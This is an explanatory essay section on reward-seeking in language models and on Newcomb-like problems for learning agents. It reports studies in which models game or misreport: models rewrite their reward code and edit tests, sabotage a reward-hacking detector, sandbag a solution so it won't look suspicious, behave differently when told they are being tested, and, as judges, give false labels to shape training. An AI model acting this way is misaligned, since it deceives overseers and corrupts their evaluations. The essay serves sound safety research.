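Language models already know about rewards, tests and graders when reinforcement learning begins, unlike the small agents in the garden and movable-block experiments. They can therefore reason about the process that scores their work and aim for the score itself. Researchers first looked for this by giving models access to their own reward code. More recent experiments change what a model believes about its grader and test whether its behaviour changes to match.

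### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks in which dishonesty earned a high reward. In the early tasks, the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's politics or flattering the user. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. A final task gave it access to a copy of the code for its own training, including the part that computed its reward. The researchers did not train the model on this task, because they wanted to see whether habits from the earlier ones would carry over.

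They carried over, but rarely. After the whole series, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of these, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop entirely. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series didn't prevent tampering either.

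Trial and error on the final task can't explain the 45 cases, since the model had never received reward for editing that code. It had learned something more general, perhaps a readiness to score well by any available means.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a setup closer to the way companies train their products. They gave a model general knowledge of how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training where such cheating was possible. Around the time the model learned to reward hack, or get a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training. It pretended to share its developers' goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward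 hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials.

Safety training based on conversations restored good behaviour in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. They think this happens because cheating is associated with other wrongdoing in the text from which models first learn, and permission to cheat breaks the association.

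Neither experiment establishes how often the models were thinking about their reward. A model could learn a fixed habit of forcing tests to pass and apply it everywhere without considering who reads the result.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader is whatever scores the model in training, tests it afterwards or monitors it in use. This definition incorporates Turner's point that training can produce a model that gets high reward without pursuing it. A model with a fixed habit of cheating is a reward hacker but may not be a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker will behave well as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

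Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the designers want, because a model that serves the grader then does the same things as one that serves the designers. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), therefore changed the models' beliefs so that serving the grader and serving the designers would require different actions.

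They start with a harmless matter of style. In the programming language Python, a program can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers take two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy reads about a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops. The other copy reads about a grader that rewards loops and users who prefer comprehensions. Both copies then write programs, and the measure is

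grader gap = Pr(comprehension | grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops) − Pr(comprehension | grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions)

The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both the grader and the users, 1 (100 percentage points) for one that always follows the grader, and −1 for one that always follows the users.

The design uses documents because telling a model in a prompt what its grader likes might not work. A capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. In some trials, models chose the users' preference because they reasoned that graders would reward it. The documents never show a model obeying the grader, since the copies might then just imitate it. The design includes users as a second party because models draw conclusions about one authority from what they learn about another. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may infer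 that users like them too, and write them to please the users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the intended authority in every case. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over the users by 81 points. The results were less convincing for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other tests. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly and that the original model already favoured the grader. Training had still moved it towards the users on those tests.

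They then tested four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Checkpoints are copies saved at different stages of training, and these came from a reinforcement learning run that trained only capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers made 36 finetuned versions of each checkpoint, covering three questions of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Pairings without the grader changed much less, which is evidence against the idea that the gap grew only because later checkpoints absorb documents better. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

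Quotation marks and loops have no moral importance, so the researchers repeated the procedure with honesty. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

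| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing, the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, considered how graders usually score such work, and then made the promise while planning to break it. The gap was also small early in training and large late in training in a second test, where a model can complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

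The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore came from the belief that honesty is rewarded. The late checkpoint plausibly already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so documents confirming this changed little. But the documents in both conditions also drew attention to honesty, and at the early checkpoint both sets lowered the rate of broken promises, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than either rate alone.

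The last experiment used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Their training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to alter the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of altering them wouldn't explain why a model would change its programming style to suit the grader.

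### What a large gap leaves open

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, because a model might think about graders when it sees programming tests and about the user's satisfaction when it chats. Most of their tasks were short and simple, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

A small gap is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and some models could recite the new facts when asked but didn't recall them while programming. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the finetuning may have failed to give Olmo beliefs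 it would act on.

Even a large gap doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model may seek it for its own sake, which the researchers call terminal reward-seeking, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining that would change its goals. Both kinds of model break the promise when they think the grader rewards doing so. If the grader lost its power over the model, they would behave differently, because only the terminal reward-seeker would still seek its approval.

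Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it is aiming at its grader either, as a toy environment by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya shows. They study what they call metagaming, reasoning about tests and oversight that lie outside the story a model has been told. They reported in a 2026 post for OpenAI that such reasoning has already affected the results of alignment tests. In their toy environment, the prompt asks for one kind of number, while a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example in which the user wanted a random odd number, the hint favoured even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint answered 4.

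The late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early one, and more often than the version of o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. It did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that it had to decode by reasoning. The model still sometimes followed the hint when Schoen and Nitishinskaya stated that doing so would be misaligned, or warned that people would review every case. Some transcripts contain reasoning that the warning was probably a bluff, and others contain reasoning that the developers secretly wanted the model to follow the hint.

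A model that thinks its developers want the even number may be trying to obey them rather than to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by setting the grader against another authority. The toy environment is therefore better evidence of how much attention the model pays to scoring than of which authority it follows when they conflict.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

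If reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking, there should be an account of how. A common training method generates several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The "advantage" of a response is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average, measured in standard deviations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the following rule for how strongly one round of training reinforces a behaviour:

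Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of responses that contain the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose responses with the behaviour score g standard deviations above the rest. The group's average lies a fraction π of the way from the lower score to the higher one, so Ā = (1 − π)g and the push is proportional to π(1 − π)g. A behaviour found in one response in ten gets about 90 times the push of a behaviour with the same g found in one in a thousand. This fits the result of Denison and colleagues, because training can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs, and their early tasks made a rare kind of behaviour more common.

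Training can reinforce a behaviour that correlates with reward without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to divide the change in a trait's average level into a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term depends on how the trait correlates with reward. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, the initial correlation between reward and a feature of the model's internal activity was associated with whether the feature grew or shrank. Thoughts about the grader could similarly spread because they tend to occur in careful responses, even if the care alone earns the reward. The same confounding misled the Q-learning agent with the blocks, but here it affects which habits the model acquires.

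Trait Selection Decomposition is a framework for measuring such pressures. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood use it in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) to describe why some traits become more common in training. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to treat the causes.

Diverse training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and separate work, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge because it can help in many environments.

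Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has 2,000 rounds, split evenly between environments. Each environment has its own trick for scoring well, which takes 100 rounds in that environment to learn. Working out what the grader will reward is a harder skill that takes 1,000 rounds to learn, but practice in any environment counts towards it. With 5 environments, each gets 400 rounds, which is more than enough to learn its trick. With 50 environments, each gets only 40, so the model can't master any of the tricks, but it still has enough rounds in total to learn to work out what graders will reward.

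*Physics of RL* describes a fuller toy model in which reward-seeking and local skills both improve with practice and partly transfer between environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more skilful or improves much faster. With more environments, it can win even if it is rarer at the start, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by one route doesn't help with the other.

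Variety in training environments by itself favours general strategies, but a sincere effort to do what the designers intend is just as general as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking wins only if it gets more reward in some environments, such as those where the grader accepts work that the designers would reject, or if it is more common or easier to learn at the start. Variety also doesn't reliably expose a competent reward-seeker, because a competent one will score well in any environment where it can guess what the grader will reward.

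### Shaping what an evaluator concludes

A model that thinks about its grader can try to influence what the grader learns. Developers' system cards, which cover a model's pre-release tests, contain several examples from 2026. Højmark and colleagues describe one from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, whose score would look ordinary on its own, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card, gives the submitted solution's error as 0.89, when the model could have reduced it almost to zero.

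Thoughts about a grader don't always appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. In Claude Fable 5, its researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation was therefore helping to produce the reward.

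According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card doesn't give the direction or size of the changes. A small experiment in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives a hint. It put Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, into a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference, with rates of 57% without it and 53% with it.

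The experiment took only a couple of days, and the line may have worked as a reminder to behave well. But peralice also found solutions that looked honest at first because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

The clearest experiment concerns models that act as judges. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which another model refuses an order on ethical grounds, for instance because it would assist mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether that model had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the instructions, transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would serve as examples of what future models should not do, while in another, transcripts labelled "compliant" would. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same.

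| Wrong labels | Truthful label discourages refusals | Truthful label doesn't discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Some judges acknowledged in their reasoning that the model had refused, then gave the wrong label to keep that behaviour from being trained away. Stricter definitions cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because it now declined to give a label. Offering the judges an official way to decline also helped, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases. Judges from other companies gave wrong labels much less often in the original version, but the researchers chose refusals that Claude models in particular tend to approve of, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison between companies.

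These judges used the label to influence the trainers' data, and through it the behavior of future models, rather than to get a high score for themselves. Because the experiment changed only the stated use of the label, it shows that the label's expected consequences affected the judges' choice.

Training can also teach a model to mislead its evaluators without any such purpose. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden faults. When the reward was a single score for each investigation, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit.

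### Another's evidence and one's own

This resembles managing the news, since the model arranges for favourable evidence without improving what the evidence is about. But the evidence is news to someone else, so a model can deceive its evaluator while knowing exactly what it is doing. The prisoner with the warning light wanted better news for himself, and he could get it only because he didn't know whether he had already rigged the light.

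The rule that an expected posterior equals the prior explains the difference. It holds when one party's probabilities are used throughout. What a model M expects its evaluator E to believe about a hypothesis H is

Σ_e Pr_M(e | A) · Pr_E(H | e)

where A is the model's act and e the evidence it produces. The first probability is the model's and the second is the evaluator's. The model knows something about A that the evaluator doesn't, so nothing forces this average to equal what the evaluator believed before.

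Suppose an evaluator thinks that half of all models are honest, and tests them by seeing whether they keep a promise. Honest models keep it 90% of the time, and the evaluator assumes that dishonest ones keep it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a kept promise raises the probability of honesty to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and a broken one lowers it to 0.125. By the evaluator's own reckoning, the average is still one half:

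0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5

Suppose a dishonest model knows that it is dishonest. If it behaves as usual, the evaluator's probability that it is honest will average 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.125 ≈ 0.31. If it makes sure to keep the promise, that probability will be 0.75. The model's opinion of itself is the same in either case. Keeping the promise causes a belief in the evaluator, as the robot with the tape caused a reading, and both EDT and CDT would recommend it to a model that aimed to make the evaluator think well of it.

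An evaluator who knows about the trick can correct for it. If dishonest models always keep the promise, the probability that a model that kept it is honest is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47, slightly lower than before the test. A broken promise would then prove that the model was honest, because only honest models break one. A dishonest model therefore has a reason to break the promise occasionally, much as Mythos Preview handed in an imperfect solution. Evaluators have to consider both what a model does and what it expects them to infer.

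A model could also keep the promise to manage its own news. Suppose it cares whether its training made it honest but can't tell. With the same figures, keeping the promise would put the probability at 0.75 and breaking it at 0.125. An evidential reasoner would keep the promise even at some cost, though this can't change how its training turned out. A causal reasoner with the same concern would see nothing to gain. (If the model could already feel which way it was inclined, Eells's defence would apply, and the act might tell it nothing new.)

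The two motives lead to similar behaviour when somebody is watching, but not in private. A model that wants to reassure an evaluator has no reason to keep a promise when it is certain that nobody will find out, but a model that wants reassurance about itself has as much reason as before, because it will know what it did. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut much less often when it read that it was in a test of behaviour, which fits concern about an evaluator better than concern about its own character. None of the experiments described here tested whether a model wants reassurance about itself.

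### Beliefs about the grader under EDT and CDT

Højmark and colleagues intervene on a model's beliefs and measure the effect, rather than observing which models think about graders and how they behave. Their experiment shows that the beliefs influence the behaviour, but not that the model reasons causally, because an evidential reasoner's choices also depend on its beliefs.

Take a model that values only the grader's approval, worth 1 if it gets it and 0 if not. Let b be its probability that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 1 − b its probability that the grader rewards honesty. If the model's choice tells it nothing about the grader's rule, then under both theories

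Break the promise and finish: b

Keep the promise: 1 − b

One copy reads documents that set b at 0.9 and breaks the promise, while the other reads documents that set b at 0.1 and keeps it. The grader gap is 100 points whether the model follows EDT or CDT. The gap would be just as large for a model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining, because its act would still cause the approval, and the approval would help it avoid retraining.

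In both theories, the right choice depends on what the agent believes, so it doesn't matter that the grader in the documents is fictional and that no reward arrives. A model that breaks a promise to please an imaginary grader is wrong about the effects of its act, but it isn't treating the act as a mere sign.

The theories could disagree if the model treated its own habits as evidence about the grader's rule. This is plausible because the grader helped form those habits in training. Suppose a model has read nothing about its grader and thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking the promise. If it breaks the promise, it takes this as a sign that its training rewarded finishing tasks, and puts the probability of that rule at 0.8. If it keeps the promise, it puts the probability at 0.3. Its overall probability for the rule is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

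| | Break the promise | Keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| CDT | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The evidential model breaks the promise, partly because breaking it is favorable evidence about what its grader likes, while the causal model keeps the promise. The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem because the rule causally precedes the choice and is a common cause of the model's habits and the approval.

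Each copy is finetuned on thousands of documents describing what the grader rewards, and a copy that is nearly certain of the rule learns almost nothing more about it from its own choice. This design makes the grader gap a good measure of what a model pursues, but it also means the gap reveals almost nothing about the model's decision theory. Detecting that would require a test in which the model's choice is still evidence about something the choice can't affect.

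## Newcomb's problem played by learning agents

Newcomb's problem is a test of this kind, and researchers have given it to learners much simpler than a language model. These learners start with no assumptions about causes or evidence. They try both options many times and adjust their choices based on the rewards. We can then compare the choices they settle on with the rational choices under EDT and CDT.

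### How an agent learns its Q-values

A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the return that follows an action. After each reward r, Q-learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. In Newcomb's problem each round ends after one choice, so the bracket reduces to r. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 6 followed by a reward of 10 becomes 6.4. Over many rounds, the Q-value becomes an average of the rewards that followed the action.

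The agent also needs a rule for turning Q-values into choices. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax agent chooses with probabilities

Pr(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(a′)/β)

where β is called the temperature. At a high temperature, the agent chooses almost evenly. As the temperature falls towards zero, it concentrates on the action with the highest Q-value.

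Because Q-values have the same conditional form as EDT's expectations, we might expect these agents to take one box.

### A predictor that reads the policy

Bell and colleagues study Newcomblike decision processes, which are ordinary reinforcement learning environments except that the rewards and the next situation can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. Their example is driverless cars. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers wouldn't know which to expect, and careful driving would probably work well. But once people know that a type of car always drives carefully, they may cut in front of it. The car's journey then depends on its reputation as well as on what it does that day.

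In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One box is then worth 10p on average, and both boxes are worth 5 + 10p. The average for the whole policy is

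p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking two boxes earns 5 more on average than taking one in every row, so an agent whose Q-values match its current policy shifts towards two boxes. With a gap of 5, a softmax agent takes one box about 27% of the time at a temperature of 5 and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. With each shift, the opaque box is empty a little more often, which lowers both averages but leaves the gap unchanged. The agent ends up earning 5, the lowest average of any policy, when always taking one box would have earned it 10. It behaves like a causal decision theorist, even though its Q-values have the evidential form.

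### Ratifiable policies and agents that never settle

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the policy is being followed. Suppose an agent keeps trying every action, its Q-values become accurate whenever its policy converges, and it increasingly takes the action with the highest Q-value. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. If the limit were not ratifiable, some other action would have a higher Q-value than one the policy takes, and the agent would eventually move towards it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy.

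An agent that stops exploring can avoid this outcome. If it never takes both boxes again, it never learns that doing so would pay more, so it can keep taking one box and earning 10.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the rewards, but the agent may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between Aleppo and Damascus, trying to avoid the city where Death is waiting. Suppose Death knows the traveller's probability a of going to Aleppo and goes there with the same probability. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the expected reward is 10(1 − a) for going to Aleppo and 10a for going to Damascus. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

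An ε-greedy agent with a small ε always strongly favours one city. Death learns to expect it there, the other city starts to look better, and the agent switches, so its policy can never converge. A softmax agent can do better because it can choose each city half the time. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Simulated softmax agents reliably found this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough.

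Even softmax agents sometimes fail to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but an agent close to that policy learns to move away from it. They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. Their ε-greedy agents went through longer and longer cycles. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that neither ε-greedy nor softmax agents can settle in this game.

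An agent that does not converge may even take one box most of the time. One example is an ε-greedy agent with ε at 1% that keeps a plain average of all its past rewards for each choice and has mostly taken one box so far. Its average for one box is about 10. When it occasionally tries two boxes, it earns about 15, because the predictor expects it to take one. After a few such rounds, its average for two boxes passes 10 and it switches. The predictor now leaves the opaque box empty, so two boxes earn only about 5. Their average soon falls below 10 again, and the agent returns to one box.

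In 10,000 rounds, this agent would take two boxes about 100 times as an experiment and about 100 times because their average payoff looked higher. It would take one box in the other 9,800 rounds and earn nearly 10 on average. Its policy keeps switching, so the theorem about convergence doesn't apply. The agent favours one box because most of its record for that action comes from periods when the predictor expected it. The same confounding misled the Q-learner in the test of decoupled approval, but here it helps the agent. If the agent had begun with a long run of random choices, its averages would have been about 5 for one box and 10 for two, and it would have settled on two boxes.

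### A predictor that foresees the action

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the choice itself with a fixed accuracy, and the player can't randomise in a way that surprises it. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process, because the chance of each reward depends only on the action. With the same boxes and an accuracy of 90%, the averages are

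One box: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Two boxes: 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6

The same Q-learning agent now learns to take one box, as it would for any predictor accuracy above 75%. It still keeps the same kind of records and chooses by the same rule, so the difference comes from the predictor.

A predictor that knows only the agent's policy can't tell which action the agent will sample. With the policy fixed, the action is therefore no evidence about what is in the opaque box, and the average reward after an action equals the action's causal effect. If the predictor foresees the action itself, the action and the box's contents are correlated even when the policy is fixed. The agent's average rewards include this correlation, so the agent chooses as EDT recommends.

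This resembles Eells's defence of EDT, except that the policy takes the place of the inclination that agents notice in themselves. It also fits MacDermott and colleagues' point that estimating causal effects requires random choices the predictor couldn't have foreseen. When the predictor knows only the policy, it can't foresee the agent's random draws, so the agent can use them to estimate those effects.

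Bell and colleagues consider the predictor that reads the policy more realistic for AI, because a program can generate numbers that look random, while somebody with its source code may be able to work out how often it will choose each action. But a language model can face either kind of predictor. Someone who runs a copy of the model with fresh random numbers learns about its policy, and someone who can also reproduce the model's random numbers may learn exactly what it will answer.

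### Scoring actions or whole policies

An agent can also learn by trying whole policies and keeping the one that earns the most. With the policy-reading predictor, it would compare averages of 5 + 5p and always take one box. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier studies of Newcomb-like problems mostly examined learners of this kind and usually found that they converge to the option EDT favours.

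The difference appears when we ask how the policy's average changes as p rises. By the product rule,

d/dp [p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p)] = [10p − (5 + 10p)] + [10p + 10(1 − p)] = −5 + 10 = 5

The first bracket, −5, is what the agent loses by taking one box more often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same. The second, +10, is what it gains because the predictor fills the box more often. A method that compares whole policies uses the total, +5, whereas the policy-gradient rule uses only the first bracket and therefore pushes the agent towards two boxes.

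In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies directly. Infra-Bayesian agents judge each policy by its worst average reward among the possibilities they can't rule out. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, the opaque box can hold 10, and the predictor reads the agent's policy with adjustable accuracy. The agent took one box whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which was the best policy. But it was given the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the experiment tests its planning, not whether it could learn to take one box.

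### When an overseer gives the score

The reward may also come from an overseer who estimates how well the agent has done. Oesterheld worked out which decision theory such an agent follows overall, for every combination of the agent's theory, the overseer's formula and what the overseer can see:

| Agent's theory | Overseer's formula | If she sees the outcome | If she sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
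| CDT | E[U \| a] | CDT | EDT |
| CDT | E[U \| do(a)] | CDT | CDT |
| EDT | E[U \| a] | EDT | EDT |
| EDT | E[U \| do(a)] | EDT | CDT |

The earlier example, in which a strict causal reasoner takes one box to get a higher score, is in the top right corner. The overseer's formula makes no difference if she sees the outcome, because she doesn't need to infer it from the agent's choice.

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's theory to prevail should have her score each action before she learns anything new about the world. Her scores will then be less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she bases her scores on both the action and the outcome, designers need to make sure the agent's theory agrees with hers.

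The analysis assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. It leaves out learning, but Bell's example suggests how a learner would behave. Suppose an overseer never sees the boxes and always awards 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking two, because that is what people who consistently make those choices earn. The reward then depends only on the action, so the Q-learning agent takes one box, even if the predictor still reads its policy.

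### EDT and CDT over several steps

Most reinforcement learning tasks involve many decisions, and an agent's later choices can also be evidence about something it can't influence. The two versions of EDT that Everitt and colleagues define for such agents differ in how much they condition on. Suppose the agent has a history h and is about to take the action a, and let e be its next observation. Action-evidential decision theory uses

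Pr(e | h, a)

while policy-evidential decision theory uses

Pr(e | h, a, the agent's plan for all later actions)

The second version treats what the agent would do later as evidence now. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this by extending their story about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Later, it may meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it is a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent already takes this plan as a sign that it is healthy, so it doesn't go to the doctor. The action-evidential agent gets no such reassurance until it meets a kitten, so it pays for the test.

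The policy-evidential agent manages the news with a choice it may never have to make. But Everitt and colleagues require plans that the agent would actually carry out, which limits the events it can make seem improbable this way. For example, it can't plan to do something bizarre if it rains and then take the plan as a sign of dry weather, because once it was raining, the bizarre act would usually not be the best one.

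CDT needs only one version because a causal agent treats a future action as an intervention from outside, so the action gives no evidence about its causes. The agent therefore makes the same predictions whether it plans one action or a whole series.

A causal agent may still pay to change its later choices. In another example, the agent can pay $300,000 before it plays Newcomb's problem to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The fine is larger than the extra $1,000, so signing commits the agent to one box. If the predictor hasn't made its prediction, signing causes it to predict one box, so the causal agent signs. With a nearly perfect predictor, it finishes with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. The evidential agents would take one box anyway, so they don't pay for the contract. If the predictor has already made its prediction, the causal agent has no reason to sign.

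### What language models answer

Unlike these agents, language models have been trained on philosophers' arguments about Newcomb's problem, so researchers can ask them what they would do. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that more capable models, and models that reasoned better about decision theory, were more likely to take one box. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model in an informal test chose one box.

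Taking one box doesn't distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), which also recommends it. The smoking lesion problem can help distinguish them. As in the story about the parasite, a common cause is at work: a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT and FDT recommend smoking to someone who enjoys it, but simple EDT recommends abstaining. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that models from early 2026 take one box and smoke. This combination fits both FDT and EDT with Eells's defence, since a smoker who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it.

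*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples when asked which decision theory is correct.

These answers may reflect what the models have read more than how they make decisions. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In its pilot tests, fewer models cooperated with a copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma than took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have a similar structure.

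DTBench, a larger set of questions, relies less on famous examples. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. The set has 407 questions with a correct answer, such as what EDT would recommend in a given case, and 130 that ask for the model's own view. The questions about views can be ambiguous. In an example from a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but a model could give it without agreeing with CDT.

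Developers have started to test their own models too. Anthropic included an evaluation of decision theory in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.

### Training a model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tested whether training can change these views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of the same model. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

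For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 responses. The researchers scored each response by its average result against the other 15 and reinforced the responses that beat the group's average. If a share c of the possible opponents cooperate, the expected scores are

Cooperate: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

Defect: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

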